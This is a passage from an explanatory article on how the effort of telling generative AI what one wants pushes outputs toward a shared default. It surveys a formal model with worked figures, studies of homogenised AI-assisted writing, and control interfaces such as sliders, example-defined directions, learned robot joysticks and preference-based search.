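Alice, who remembers a street at 1, sends half a bit and on average gets a street halfway between that one and the average street. Someone who remembers a street at 2 sends 1.1 bits and on average gets one at 1.57.

People at the edge of the default region, at about 0.87, get the worst matches. They are unusual enough for the default to be noticeably wrong, but not quite unusual enough for a correction to be worth the effort. People further out get closer matches because they put in more effort, but their total loss is still higher because it includes that effort.

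For people near the mean, a vague message can make the output worse. If someone at 0.5 sent half a bit, the average squared miss would rise from 0.25 to about 0.31, because the error in the message would add more to the miss than the information removed.

### Why the outputs are more alike than the people

With $\lambda=1$, about 61% of people have preferences within 0.87 of the mean, and they all get exactly the same street. Most of the others get something more ordinary than they wanted. The outputs have a variance of about 0.53, compared with 1 for the preferences. This happens even though nobody has made a mistake and the AI has produced the best output it could from what people told it.

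Making communication easier restores much of the variety. If $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.25, Alice sends 1.5 bits instead of half a bit, and her average output rises from 0.5 to 0.875. The default region shrinks to about 0.61 on either side of the mean and contains 46% of people. Castro and colleagues prove that, when everyone uses the AI, easier communication always makes the outputs more varied, and their variance approaches that of the preferences as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

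People can also do the work themselves, which gets them exactly what they want but takes a fixed amount of effort. If that effort and $\lambda$ are both 1, everyone beyond about 1.45, or roughly 15% of the population, works alone. These people have the most unusual tastes, so their work adds a lot of variety. Making communication harder can therefore increase variety by driving more people away from the AI, but those people lose the time it would have saved them.

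So far the default has been the population's average taste, but a company may train its AI towards something else. Suppose the default moves to 0.1. Everyone who accepts it now gets a slightly shabbier street. Slightly fewer than half of users gain and the rest lose, but the gains and losses nearly cancel. A company that monitored average satisfaction might therefore miss the bias, even though it would appear in a large share of the pictures.

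### Training the next model on the compromises

The outputs may later become training data. In the simplest version of this loop, each new AI learns what people want from the previous round's outputs, while people's actual preferences stay the same. With $\lambda=1$, the second AI would learn that 61% of people want exactly the average street.

An AI is harder to steer if it assumes that people's tastes hardly vary. To move it halfway from its default to the message, the error in the message must have the same variance that the AI assumes tastes have. This takes half a bit when the assumed variance is 1, but it would take 3.3 bits if that variance had fallen to 0.01 and the assumed distribution were still a bell curve. Some users would give up and accept the default, and the next AI would learn from even less variety.

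Whether everyone ends up with the same output depends on how far the most unusual preferences are from the mean. If none is further than some distance $B$, no one loses more than $B^2$ by accepting the default. The effort of writing a message precise enough to change the output eventually exceeds $B^2$, so even the users with the most unusual tastes stop sending one. Castro and colleagues prove that variety then disappears completely after a finite number of rounds.

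If there is no limit to how unusual a preference can be, some people always have a reason to keep communicating, so variety never collapses completely in a finite number of rounds. It could still shrink towards zero, and Castro and colleagues believe it does when preferences follow a bell curve, but nobody has proved it. If very unusual preferences are common enough that the variance of preferences is infinite, the variance of the outputs stays infinite too. Any real population has a most unusual member, so the case with a limit is probably the most relevant, though the theorem doesn't specify how many rounds the collapse would take.

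Outputs may not move smoothly towards the default. In simulations, they gathered both at the default and around a few alternatives on either side. Once a cluster forms, the AI tends to round nearby requests towards it, so people would see several standard streets instead of one.

Making communication easier, by lowering $\lambda$, can reverse the loop, but only if it happens soon enough. If $\lambda$ falls fast enough, the variance of the outputs returns fully to that of the preferences. If it falls slowly and preferences are bounded, the AI can end up assigning all probability to a single preference. Messages then have no effect on its output, so making them easier to send no longer helps.

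The option of working alone prevents a complete collapse. As the AI gets worse at serving people with unusual tastes, they leave and do the work themselves, which puts their real preferences back into the training data. The next AI serves them better, so they return, and the decline starts again. Castro and colleagues prove that the variance never falls below some positive level if the effort of working alone is finite and the same for everyone. This protection weakens if people with unusual tastes lose the skill to work without AI.

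Developers can also add human work to the training data, but the effect depends heavily on whose work they add. In one simulation, adding work from the most unusual 1% of people kept the output variance at 0.57. Adding work from the 50% closest to the mean kept it at only 0.05, because the AI was already producing that kind of output.

This loop differs from what researchers usually call model collapse, in which models get worse when developers train them on the output of earlier models. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) includes that deterioration in a model of how people choose between doing a task themselves, using AI and not doing it at all. The effect on welfare depends on how severe the deterioration is and how much reason people have to do the task without AI. In Castro and colleagues' model, variety falls because users save effort,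 even though the AI always makes the best use of what it has learned.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Real preferences have many dimensions. Castro and colleagues expect the same forces to act on each one, and a simple extension suggests the problem gets worse. Suppose a street has 20 independent features and someone's taste differs from the mean by 0.5 on each. With $\lambda=1$, no single feature is worth mentioning. But the squared misses add up to $20\times0.25=5$, so a person with no unusual tastes can still get a picture that is wrong in many small ways, and might well prefer to work alone.

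The assumption that the AI always returns its single best guess also matters, because image models produce a different picture with each seed. If the AI instead drew at random from the tastes it considered possible, people who said nothing would get outputs as varied as the population's preferences. But that variety would be unrelated to what each person wanted, so varied outputs don't prove that people got what they wanted. Their average squared miss would rise from $\theta^2$ to $\theta^2+1$.

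Users in the theory also know what the default is. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* by asking 300 Americans to make choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet or to give to a stranger, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. Experience with AI did not make the predictions measurably more accurate.

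People who think the default is closer to their own taste than it is will accept it too readily. Suppose everyone believes the default lies a fifth of the way from the mean to their own taste. With $\lambda=1$, they would say nothing if they were within 1.08 of the mean instead of 0.87, which raises the share who say nothing from 61% to 72%. This mistake probably matters most when an AI agent acts without showing its work. Someone who sees the output, as Alice sees her picture, can still correct it.

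### Do people write more alike with AI?

There is strong evidence that people accept outputs they did not quite want. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable than stories by people working alone, but the stories were also more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that working with AI lowered the diversity of ideas by about 0.86 standard deviations. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalysed data from four studies using several measures of similarity and found that ideas produced with AI were less diverse in all 32 comparisons.

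Most of this evidence is consistent with the theory but does not test it. At least one of the four reanalysed studies compared human ideas with ideas generated by GPT-4, which shows that the AI's output is uniform but not why a user would settle for it. Doshi and Hauser's writers may have adopted an idea because it was better than their own, or because it was hard to think of anything else after reading it. Castro and colleagues leave out both possibilities, since they assume that users have fixed preferences and that the AI is no better at the task than the user.

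*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) studied people writing metaphors with AI help at different stages and found that the loss of variety was concentrated where the AI supplied the ideas. When people came up with the ideas themselves, a diverse group still produced more diverse metaphors. This suggests that the first idea people see limits what they consider afterwards. But people who bring their own idea have also told the AI much more about what they want, so the result is also compatible with the effort theory.

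A shared default seems to be part of the cause on either account. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that having the AI adopt a range of personas can reduce the similarity. This gives people different starting points but does not necessarily bring any of them closer to what they wanted.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) is the closest test of the effort theory. In the study, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches for a camera, with or without a chatbot. Half could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality. If people accept generic text because improving it isn't worth the trouble, a reward for originality should make the texts more varied. Among people who had a chatbot, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied on six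 of seven measures based on meaning or style. The stories mostly showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

Other details also fit the theory. The AI's first full drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the texts people finally submitted, so people's effort did move their texts away from the default. But the final texts were usually still more alike than those of people without AI. Most participants either relied heavily on the AI's wording or used little of it, which loosely resembles the theory's split between those who accept the default and those who work alone.

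However, the extra variety came largely from people's own editing. Story writers whom Jo and Raghavan rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, but this added little variety. Pitch writers spent hardly any more time prompting but kept less of the AI's text. This doesn't contradict Castro and colleagues, who count editing as part of the message, but better prompting tools might achieve less than their theory suggests. The bonus also paid people to differ from others, which may have changed what they wanted to write as well as how hard they worked.

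Participants with more AI experience kept more of the AI's wording, and their texts were more alike. This goes against a simple reading of the theory, in which telling an AI what one wants should take less effort with practice, and so lead to more individual texts. Perhaps the experienced participants trusted the AI more or cared more about saving time.

The default also seems to differ from average human taste. In Jo and Raghavan's study, the AI stories clustered apart from the human ones, and many AI stories opened with the narrator waking up. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when models from three companies revised student essays, they all shifted the essays in the same direction, into a region with no human essays. If the models had only moved each student's view toward the typical student's, the revised essays would have stayed among the human ones. The shifts occurred even when the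 models were asked for only minimal edits, so they come at least partly from the models and not from users saving effort.

### Do people know what they are giving up?

In the theory, people know that the output isn't quite what they wanted and decide that it will do. Abdulhai and colleagues provide some direct evidence of this. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had it write much of the essay said the result was less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied. The share of their essays that were neutral was also 69% higher, as one would expect if the AI made strong opinions more moderate.

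But these heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the essay from the start. They also didn't report struggling significantly less with the writing than people who worked alone, so if they gave up their own voice to save effort, they apparently didn't feel they had saved much.

Others may not notice the compromise. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until they sounded like their own writing. Editing moved the texts towards each writer's usual style, as measured by a program, but they remained closer to the AI's. The writers rated them as no less representative of their style than texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future.

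The program's scores agreed only weakly with the writers' own ratings. It may have picked up features of style that the writers don't care about, in which case they lost nothing that mattered to them. The writers may also have missed traces of the AI that someone who knows them well would spot. Easier editing would not remove those traces, because people only correct what they notice.

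## What makes a small set of controls usable?

Better controls are one way to make asking easier, so that people are less tempted to accept the default. Sliders and joysticks also let people ask without having to find words. The earlier calculations showed that a few controls can reach only a small part of what a model can produce, even if the user sets each one perfectly. In practice, people set some controls more accurately than others.

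### One slider, one change

Suppose Alice has two sliders for placing the bakery in her picture. If one moves it sideways and the other moves it up and down, she can correct its horizontal and vertical positions separately. If the sliders move it along two different diagonals, she can still put it anywhere, but moving either slider to correct its height also shifts it sideways. These entangled controls can produce the same pictures as the first, disentangled pair, but they are harder to use.

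Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, measured how much harder some sets of controls are to use than others. Participants saw two pictures from the same generator and moved sliders to turn one into the other. Since the generator had made both, a solution always existed. A percentage on the screen showed how closely the pictures matched, and participants could skip a picture after trying for 30 seconds.

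The dSprites dataset contains pictures of simple shapes that differ in form, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The researchers built a disentangled model, in which each of five sliders controlled one of these properties. They compared it with a plain autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures into a few numbers and reconstruct them, but isn't trained to give each number a separate meaning. The same 15 people used both models, and completed 75% of the pictures with the disentangled model and 15% with the autoencoder. The figure was 51% for a variational autoencoder, whose training also keeps the numbers close to a bell curve. Its sliders were partly disentangled, though one participant noticed that two of them moved the shape diagonally.

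People who understood the sliders could set them in one pass. The others tended to move one slider until the percentage stopped rising, then try the next. One participant found this so easy that they could have held a conversation while doing it. Alice has no percentage to watch, but she can often tell whether a picture has moved closer to her memory. Some systems use only that judgement, without sliders.

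With handwritten digits, people completed 72% of the pictures using the most disentangled model and 38% using an autoencoder. The better model had a selector that let people choose the digit directly, which every participant in a smaller interview study mentioned. A similar model without the selector still reached about 62%, so the selector doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement over the autoencoder. A different group of 15 people used each model, so the ten-point difference between the two similar models could be chance.

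The model with the selector and disentangled sliders was easier to use, but it reproduced digits it had not seen in training less accurately than the autoencoder did. Its average squared error was 20.8, compared with 15.5 for the autoencoder, so it could match fewer real digits. These completion rates don't reflect that difference because each model supplied its own targets, and nobody had to attempt a digit that the model could not make.

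A smaller range of pictures might also make any target easier to find by accident. Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the model without the selector had the smallest range of the three models but still did worse than the model with the selector.

### How many sliders?

In their face-matching experiment with 138 people, Dang and colleagues estimated that each additional slider raised the number of slider movements by 19% and the number of switches between sliders by 27%. With more sliders, people also took longer, finished further from the target and found the task more frustrating. If the 19% compounded, ten sliders would take nearly five times as many movements as one, although Dang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly linear. Everyone worked up from one slider to ten, so practice should have made the later tasks easier, though tiredness may have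 made them harder.

Dang and colleagues advise designers to show at most three to five sliders at once. They base this advice on a study of unlabelled sliders chosen by a program. Of the 78 participants who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels. They expect sliders with clearer meanings to take less effort to use, so a photo editor with eight sliders for familiar settings like brightness and contrast doesn't necessarily have too many.

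Ross and colleagues tested the same digit models with five and ten dimensions. With ten, average completion fell only slightly, from 73% to 71% for the model with the selector and from 38% to 35% for the autoencoder. But the median autoencoder user went from three digits out of seven to one, the lowest possible result because the analysis excluded anyone who rebuilt none. It kept only 42% of the people who tried the ten-slider autoencoder, compared with 88% for the ten-slider model with the selector. If everyone excluded had scored zero, the averages would be about 15% for the autoencoder and 62% for the model with the selector.

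The better model's ten sliders may also have stayed usable because the extra ones did little. Going from five dimensions to ten only cut its error on new digits from 20.8 to 20.7, while the autoencoder's error fell from 15.5 to 7.2. In the interview study, people felt they understood the ten-slider version less well, rating their understanding 2.4 out of 5 instead of 3.6. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can handle ten sliders that each make an important difference.

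### Seeing the effect in advance

Unlike a label, which describes what a slider does in general, a preview shows what it would do to the current picture. Dang and colleagues put a strip of five small faces along each slider, each showing the result of moving the slider to that position. When the user moved one slider, the program redrew the strips on all the others.

Without the previews, people tended to try the sliders from top to bottom, and their first moves often took them further from the target. With previews, they went more directly to a slider that looked useful. They made 17% fewer movements and overshot the right setting 28% less often, and the number of movements stopped increasing once there were about four sliders.

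Yet people whose sliders had preview pictures were not measurably faster or more accurate than people with plain sliders. Studying the pictures takes time, and updating all of them took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds. Faster hardware would remove the update delay, so previews might save time today. The delay explains the lack of any gain in accuracy less convincingly. Perhaps people with plain sliders kept going until their result was just as good.

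Previews can also help people find a setting without teaching them what the slider does. In another test by Ross and colleagues, people saw a picture and example pictures for one slider, then judged whether that slider was at a low, medium or high setting. For graphs of wavy lines, they were right 81% of the time with the entangled autoencoder and 65% with the disentangled model. In interviews, participants said they had only matched the pictures by eye. Some of the disentangled model's questions were also nearly impossible, because a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one. The difference between the two models was much clearer when people moved the sliders to reach a target than when they looked at examples.

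LatentGandr, from April 2026, gives the user previews of whole regions as well as single sliders. The user starts with a map of small pictures, each representing a neighbourhood of the latent space, and picks the one that looks most like the target. The program then shows grids of pictures, and each grid varies two local directions at once. If Alice wanted a narrow street, she could start from a picture that resembles one instead of working out which sliders narrow a wide avenue.

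Li and colleagues compared this tool, LatentGandr, with the preview sliders in a pilot study. Fifteen students tried to rebuild six pictures of wild animals with each interface, using eight dimensions. Accuracy was similar, but LatentGandr took more interactions and more time. Li and colleagues conclude that their tool outperforms methods like GANSlider, and its local directions do fit the model's latent codes better, but the students did not get better results with it.

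Participants found the map easier to start with and the sliders easier for fine adjustments, and some suggested using one after the other. This seems sensible, since correcting a wrong region takes many slider movements, while a map with enough pictures for fine adjustments would be tedious to search.

### Letting the user define the slider

A designer who chooses the sliders in advance has to guess what people will want to change. Alice might want her street to look more like the older streets she remembers, in a way that no slider captures and she cannot name. In *PolyGandr*, from October 2026, the user makes the slider by pointing to examples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGandr*, build each change from a starting picture, two contrasting groups of pictures and a step size:

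$$z_{\text{new}}=z_0+\alpha\,(\bar z_+-\bar z_-).$$

Here $z_0$ is the latent code of the starting picture, and $\bar z_+$ and $\bar z_-$ are the average codes of the two groups. The user sets the step size $\alpha$ with a slider. Alice could put streets with the right look in one group and streets without it in the other, then apply the difference to her own picture.

The difference between the two groups' averages includes every trait on which the groups differ, including ones the user didn't mean to change. Suppose a user wants to make a face older and compares a group of older faces, with an average age of 65 and 70% men, to a group of younger faces, with an average age of 25 and 30% men. The resulting direction adds 40 years but also makes the face more masculine. If both groups had the same share of men, this side effect would largely cancel out.

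Li and colleagues ran into this problem in a demonstration with StyleGAN2. Their direction for age worked on two starting faces, but at the far end of the path the woman's face also changed gender. They fixed this by adjusting which pictures contributed to the younger group. The user does this by dragging nearby examples around on a canvas, where examples closer to the centre count more in the average. Users can therefore correct a slider without a technical understanding of the latent space, provided they notice the unwanted change and can find better examples.

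The method also works with a diffusion model, though less smoothly. Averaging the codes of several chairs in Stable Diffusion XL gave blurred pictures, so the program adds noise to the average and has the model remove that noise. Showing a whole path of chairs takes several seconds, which makes it harder to explore by dragging.

The evidence so far shows what the tool can do, but not whether people get better results with it. Besides the demonstrations, one engineer spent 40 minutes using it to design shapes for cut metal sheets that unfold into structures. The map encouraged the engineer to try very different shapes, but he or she preferred to make the final adjustments by moving a shape's corners directly. Averaging examples may be most useful when a person has no better way to describe the change, unlike an engineer who knows which corner is wrong.

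### Controls that depend on the situation

A direction that ages one face well may distort another, because the latent space is curved and the same step can have different effects in different places. LatentGandr deals with this by using local directions. Another way is to make the control depend on the situation, as the learned joystick control for robot arms does.

Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, trained a decoder $\phi$ that turns the joystick input $z$ and the arm's current state $s$ into a movement of all its joints, $a=\phi(z,s)$. The training data are demonstrations in which somebody guides the arm by hand. An encoder compresses each demonstrated movement into as many numbers as the joystick has axes, and the decoder learns to recover the movement from those numbers and the state. Training minimises

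$$\lVert a-\phi(z,s)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big).$$

The first term is the error in the recovered movement. The encoder outputs a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and the second term penalises it when this curve strays far from a standard one. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages mappings in which a slight push makes the robot empty the whole glass.

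Losey and colleagues state three requirements for such a control:

- **Controllability:** for any two states in the demonstrations, some series of joystick inputs takes the arm from one to the other.
- **Consistency:** the same input has a similar effect in nearby states. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows movement $a$, and $d_M$ measures a difference that matters for the task, such as the tilt of a cup, then $d_M\big(T(s_1,\phi(z,s_1)),\,T(s_2,\phi(z,s_2))\big)<\epsilon$ whenever $\lVert s_1-s_2\rVert<\delta$, for some positive $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.
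- **Scaling:** larger inputs produce larger movements. Formally, the change in state grows without limit as $z$ does.

A control can meet some of these requirements and still be of little use. In one simulation, an arm with five joints had to move its hand along a wave using a single input. A fixed mapping from principal component analysis had the most regular relationship between input and movement, but it often could not get the hand to the goal. Two decoders that took the arm's state into account responded slightly less regularly, but on average they ended up 6% and 11% as far from the goal as the fixed mapping did. Two otherwise similar decoders without that information did no better than the fixed mapping.

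In the first user study, ten people steered a fork to a chosen piece of food and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. Their success rate was higher than that of 24 people in an existing dataset who had used conventional joystick control with various amounts of automatic help. The new group was also faster and used the joystick less than the people who had the most effective kind of help. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, so the difference may not be entirely due to the controls.

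The second study is stronger evidence, because the same 11 people used both methods. They had the robot pour ingredients into a bowl, put away the containers and stir. The conventional control used two joysticks and a button for switching between moving and rotating the hand. The learned control used one joystick, and the robot had trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. With the learned control, people finished faster, used the joystick less and found the task easier. They didn't clearly prefer it, though, and some said they enjoyed the greater freedom of the conventional control.

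By 2021, Losey and colleagues had added automatic help to the learned control. The robot estimates which item the person wants and blends its own movement towards that item with the person's input. Ten people cut tofu and prepared a marshmallow dessert faster with this combination than with either feature alone. During the dessert task, they turned the fork as needed with the learned control, but with conventional control and the same automatic help they kept it in a stabbing position even when they needed to scoop. Two disabled adults who regularly use assistive devices also completed eating tasks faster and more accurately with learned control.

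The robot's help can prevent a person from switching to a different goal. In simulations with two cups, a user who first headed for the wrong cup could not move away from it once the robot was confident that it was the target, because every joystick direction then produced a different way of grasping that cup. Losey and colleagues solved this by rewarding the decoder during training for keeping movements towards every cup available.

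People also differ in what they expect each joystick direction to do. The robot can show a person a few movements and ask which push they would use for each. In simulations, ten answers were enough to match the controls to a person's expectations nearly as well as 1,000 did, as long as the program also assumed some regularities, such as that opposite pushes should undo each other.

### Setting a few values and leaving the rest

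Sliders and joysticks give the user a fixed set of controls. The speech model by Iliescu and colleagues instead lets the user choose which values to set. An actor who wants to stress one word could increase the pitch and length of its main vowel and leave every other sound in the sentence to the model.

To make this possible, the model has to accept any number of values in any positions. It turns each value, its position in the sentence and its type (pitch, energy or duration) into a vector. It then combines these vectors in a weighted average whose weights add up to one, so the summary has the same form whether there are four values or forty. A decoder uses this summary, the words, the speaker and the speaking style to generate all the values for the sentence.

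Iliescu and colleagues compared this with a more ordinary design that marks missing values as blank. Versions of that design worked best when the number of blanks was close to the number used in training. The new model had a lower error than all of them from no values to 256, which suggests that users don't have to follow a particular pattern.

The model uses the user's values as evidence about the delivery they want, and may not reproduce them exactly. The researchers also tried starting from a default delivery and replacing only the values the user had chosen. This matches the user's choices exactly, but the result can be inconsistent, such as a single high note in an otherwise flat phrase. The model came closer to a target recording than this method did when between 4 and 70 values were available.

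The four-to-one result in the listening test came from 20 native speakers of Latin American Spanish. They heard a reference recording and chose which of two synthetic versions, one made with the four values and one without, sounded closer to it. The result shows that the values moved the delivery toward the reference, but the test didn't measure whether listeners found the speech better in general or whether four values were enough for a close match.

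Because the values came from recordings, a program could also use the target to choose them. In the test of how quickly the error falls, the program compared each attempt with the target and then set the value that was furthest off. A person with only an idea of how the sentence should sound would have to notice that a vowel was too short and then estimate how long it should be. Real users might need many more than four values, or might do better by recording themselves saying the sentence.

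### What each design takes away

All these designs save effort by leaving some decisions to the model, and each makes certain results hard or impossible to request.

| Design | What the user decides | What the model or its designer decides | What becomes hard to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders along main directions (GANSlider) | A position on each slider | What each slider changes | Anything that varies in other directions |
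| Map and local grids (LatentGandr) | A region, then positions within it | The regions and their directions | Details that vary little within the region |
| Contrasting examples (PolyGandr) | A starting picture, two groups and a step size | Everything else that changes along with the contrast | Changes that the available examples don't show |
| Learned joystick control | The direction and size of each push | How all the joints move together | Movements unlike the demonstrations |
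| A few speech values | Which values to set, and to what | All the other values, and adjustments to the chosen ones | Deliveries unlike those in the training recordings |

These losses resemble the pull towards the default, but more effort doesn't necessarily overcome them. A writer can avoid an AI's standard phrasing by adding a sentence to the prompt, but a voice actor who wants an unnatural delivery may find that the speech model keeps making it sound natural, because it is designed to produce plausible speech.

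Some limits are also easier to notice than others. In the cooking study, one participant accidentally turned the robot's arm upside down while trying to pour flour. Nobody had demonstrated how to recover from that position, and the participant could not guide the arm back, but the problem was obvious. Someone using eight sliders to match an animal cannot tell whether any combination of settings will produce the right picture, so they may spend a long time looking for one that the sliders cannot make.

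An interface can help by showing where its limits are. When the engineer using PolyGandr chose a shape that could not be manufactured, the program displayed a warning but didn't show how to fix the problem. The engineer recovered by trial and error, and suggested that the map should show the nearest workable designs and which requirements to relax. A similar warning would be harder to provide for image sliders, because the program has no access to the picture the user has in mind.

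Nobody has compared all these designs on the same task, and the studies compare them with different alternatives. The robot experiments give the best evidence that learned controls help people do what they want, but they involve a narrow set of tasks for which somebody can provide demonstrations. Pictures have no comparable list of tasks, so it is harder to choose the right few controls in advance. This makes letting users define their own controls more attractive, although the benefits are still unproven.

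People can also use simple controls for most of the work and switch to more detailed ones when the simple ones fail. Losey and colleagues propose that robots switch between learned and conventional control, which would have let the participant with the upside-down arm turn it back. A speech editor could likewise let the user overwrite individual values after the model has filled in the rest. In tests by Iliescu and colleagues, overwriting alone became the more accurate method only beyond about 70 values, which is more than most people would change in one sentence.

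## Can choosing among outputs replace describing them?

People can communicate a lot just by comparing options. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives the example of an optician, who can prescribe millions of different lenses. The patient doesn't know the lenses' measurements but can tell which of two lenses makes the letters on the wall look better, and a handful of such answers usually leads to the right glasses. Alice could steer an image model the same way. When she can no longer describe what is wrong with the model's picture of her street, she may still see at once which of two new pictures is closer to what she wants.

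Comparing is also more reliable than rating. To give a picture seven out of ten, Alice would need some idea of how good the other pictures could be, which she doesn't have at the start. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) adds that people's standards can drift during a session and depend too much on the first examples they see. Choosing between pictures on the same screen mostly avoids these problems.

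### Breeding game levels

Interactive evolution is an early form of steering by choice. A program shows a set of outputs, the person picks favourites, and the program produces the next set by combining and randomly changing them. The computer artist Karl Sims evolved pictures this way in 1991, and the website Picbreeder later let the public use the method.

Schrum, Gutierrez and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks*, used an interface like Picbreeder's to breed levels for the video games Super Mario Bros. and The Legend of Zelda. A GAN turns five latent numbers into a stretch of a Mario level, or ten into a room in Zelda. The user sees 20 candidates and picks some as parents. The program copies the parents into the next generation and fills the rest of it with their offspring. Each offspring has an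 even chance of combining numbers from two parents. Each of its numbers may then change at random, with a probability that the user can set from 30% to 97%.

People often find interactive evolution frustrating because they have to look through so many bad candidates. A GAN reduces this problem because it has learned what levels look like, so nearly everything it produces is at least plausible.

Twenty-two people tried to design the "coolest" level they could, spending five minutes with evolution, five with sliders that changed the latent numbers directly, and five with both. Of the 21 who stated a preference between the two methods, 13 preferred the sliders, and 14 of the 22 said that having both led to better levels. Sliders compete well with evolution when each piece has only five or ten numbers, but they would probably do much worse with StyleGAN2's 512.

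Evolution can also get stuck after a few rounds, when all 20 candidates resemble one another and none of their offspring is an improvement. Schrum and colleagues therefore added a button that replaces selected levels with random new ones. Each generation also depends only on the latest favourites, so the program makes no use of what the user has already rejected.

### Building a model of someone's taste

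Preferential Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of a person's taste to the whole history of their choices, and uses that model to decide what to show next. Rajagopalan and colleagues describe the method in detail, and it has four parts.

**The model of taste.** Let $x$ be a setting of the controls, such as a latent code, and let $f(x)$ be how much Alice likes the resulting picture. The program cannot observe $f$, so it starts from the assumption that she will like similar settings about equally. In mathematical terms, it treats $f$ as a Gaussian process. This means that the values of $f$ at any group of settings follow a joint bell curve, in which the values at nearby settings are strongly correlated. A common formula for the correlation is

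$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

**The likelihood of a choice.** Alice doesn't always pick the picture she would like best on reflection. If her impression of each picture is its true value plus a random error of a suitable kind, the probability that she picks picture $w$ out of $K$ is

$$P(w\mid f)=\frac{e^{f_w}}{e^{f_1}+\dots+e^{f_K}}.$$

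If one of four pictures has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, Alice picks the best one 48% of the time. If its value were 3, she would pick it 87% of the time.

**The update.** After each choice, the program revises its estimate of $f$ with Bayes' rule:

$$P(f\mid \text{choices})\;\propto\;P(f)\prod_{m}P(w_m\mid f).$$

The result has no exact formula, so programs usually find the most probable values of $f$ and fit a bell curve around them. For example, suppose the values of pictures A and B start out uncorrelated, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Alice chooses A, their most probable values become 0.34 and −0.34. If the value of a third picture, C, has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and none with B's, its estimate rises to 0.27, even though Alice has never seen C. The program can therefore use one choice to update its estimates for many other pictures.

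**The rule for what to show next.** The program could show the picture with the highest estimate, but it would then keep returning to what it already knows. A common alternative is to show the picture with the highest expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x)-f^*,\,0)\big],$$

where $f^*$ is the value of the best picture so far. Suppose this value is 0. A picture with an estimate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. A picture with an estimate of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.35. The program shows the uncertain picture, even though it is slightly more likely to be worse than the current best.

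### Pairs, lines, planes and blends

Early versions of this method showed two pictures at a time, the best so far and the one with the highest expected improvement. A later version put a slider between the two, so the person could pick any point on the line connecting them. Koyama and colleagues extended the line to a plane, with the current best setting at its centre and the setting with the highest expected improvement at one corner. The program then chooses the perpendicular direction that maximizes the average expected improvement over the plane.

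The user sees only a grid of pictures from the plane. Clicking a picture zooms in around it and halves the spacing between the options. After four clicks, the program takes the final picture as the user's choice and constructs a new plane. With a five-by-five grid, the four clicks can select any of 61 × 61 = 3,721 points.

In simulations, this method needed fewer rounds than the slider. Koyama and colleagues also used it to adjust a photograph's colours through 12 settings, and were satisfied after four rounds. Designing a body from the description of a character in *The Maltese Falcon* took seven rounds, and designing one for Spider-Man took ten. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how long other people would take. A small preliminary study suggested that novices could also adjust photographs this way. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*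 (2025) keeps the same kind of two-dimensional search.

The latent space of a GAN is much larger than 12 settings. Chong, Shen and colleagues, in *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search*, searched a space of around 512 dimensions by showing four pictures, each with its own slider. The sliders set the weights of a blend,

$$z=a_1z_1+a_2z_2+a_3z_3+a_4z_4,\qquad a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4=1,$$

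where $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the latent codes of the four pictures. The user adjusts the sliders until the blend looks as good as possible. The blend then becomes one of the next four pictures, and the program chooses three new ones. Any one round covers only a three-dimensional piece of the space, but each new set of pictures supplies fresh directions.

Users could also mark part of the blend. One tool keeps a region, and another erases a region that the user dislikes but can't say why. The program then looks for pictures that differ as much as possible from the blend in the erased region. In two user studies, people got closer to a reference picture with this system than with iGAN, in which they had to draw what they wanted. Novices often couldn't draw what they wanted accurately, as Chong and colleagues had noticed, but recognising a better face doesn't require drawing skill.

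### How many choices does it take?

A person who picks one of $K$ pictures conveys at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 1 bit for a pair, 2 bits for four pictures and 3.3 bits for ten. The choice reaches this limit only if all the options are equally likely to be picked. If the program could predict the choice among four pictures with 90% confidence, and the other three were equally likely, the choice would convey only about 0.6 bits on average.

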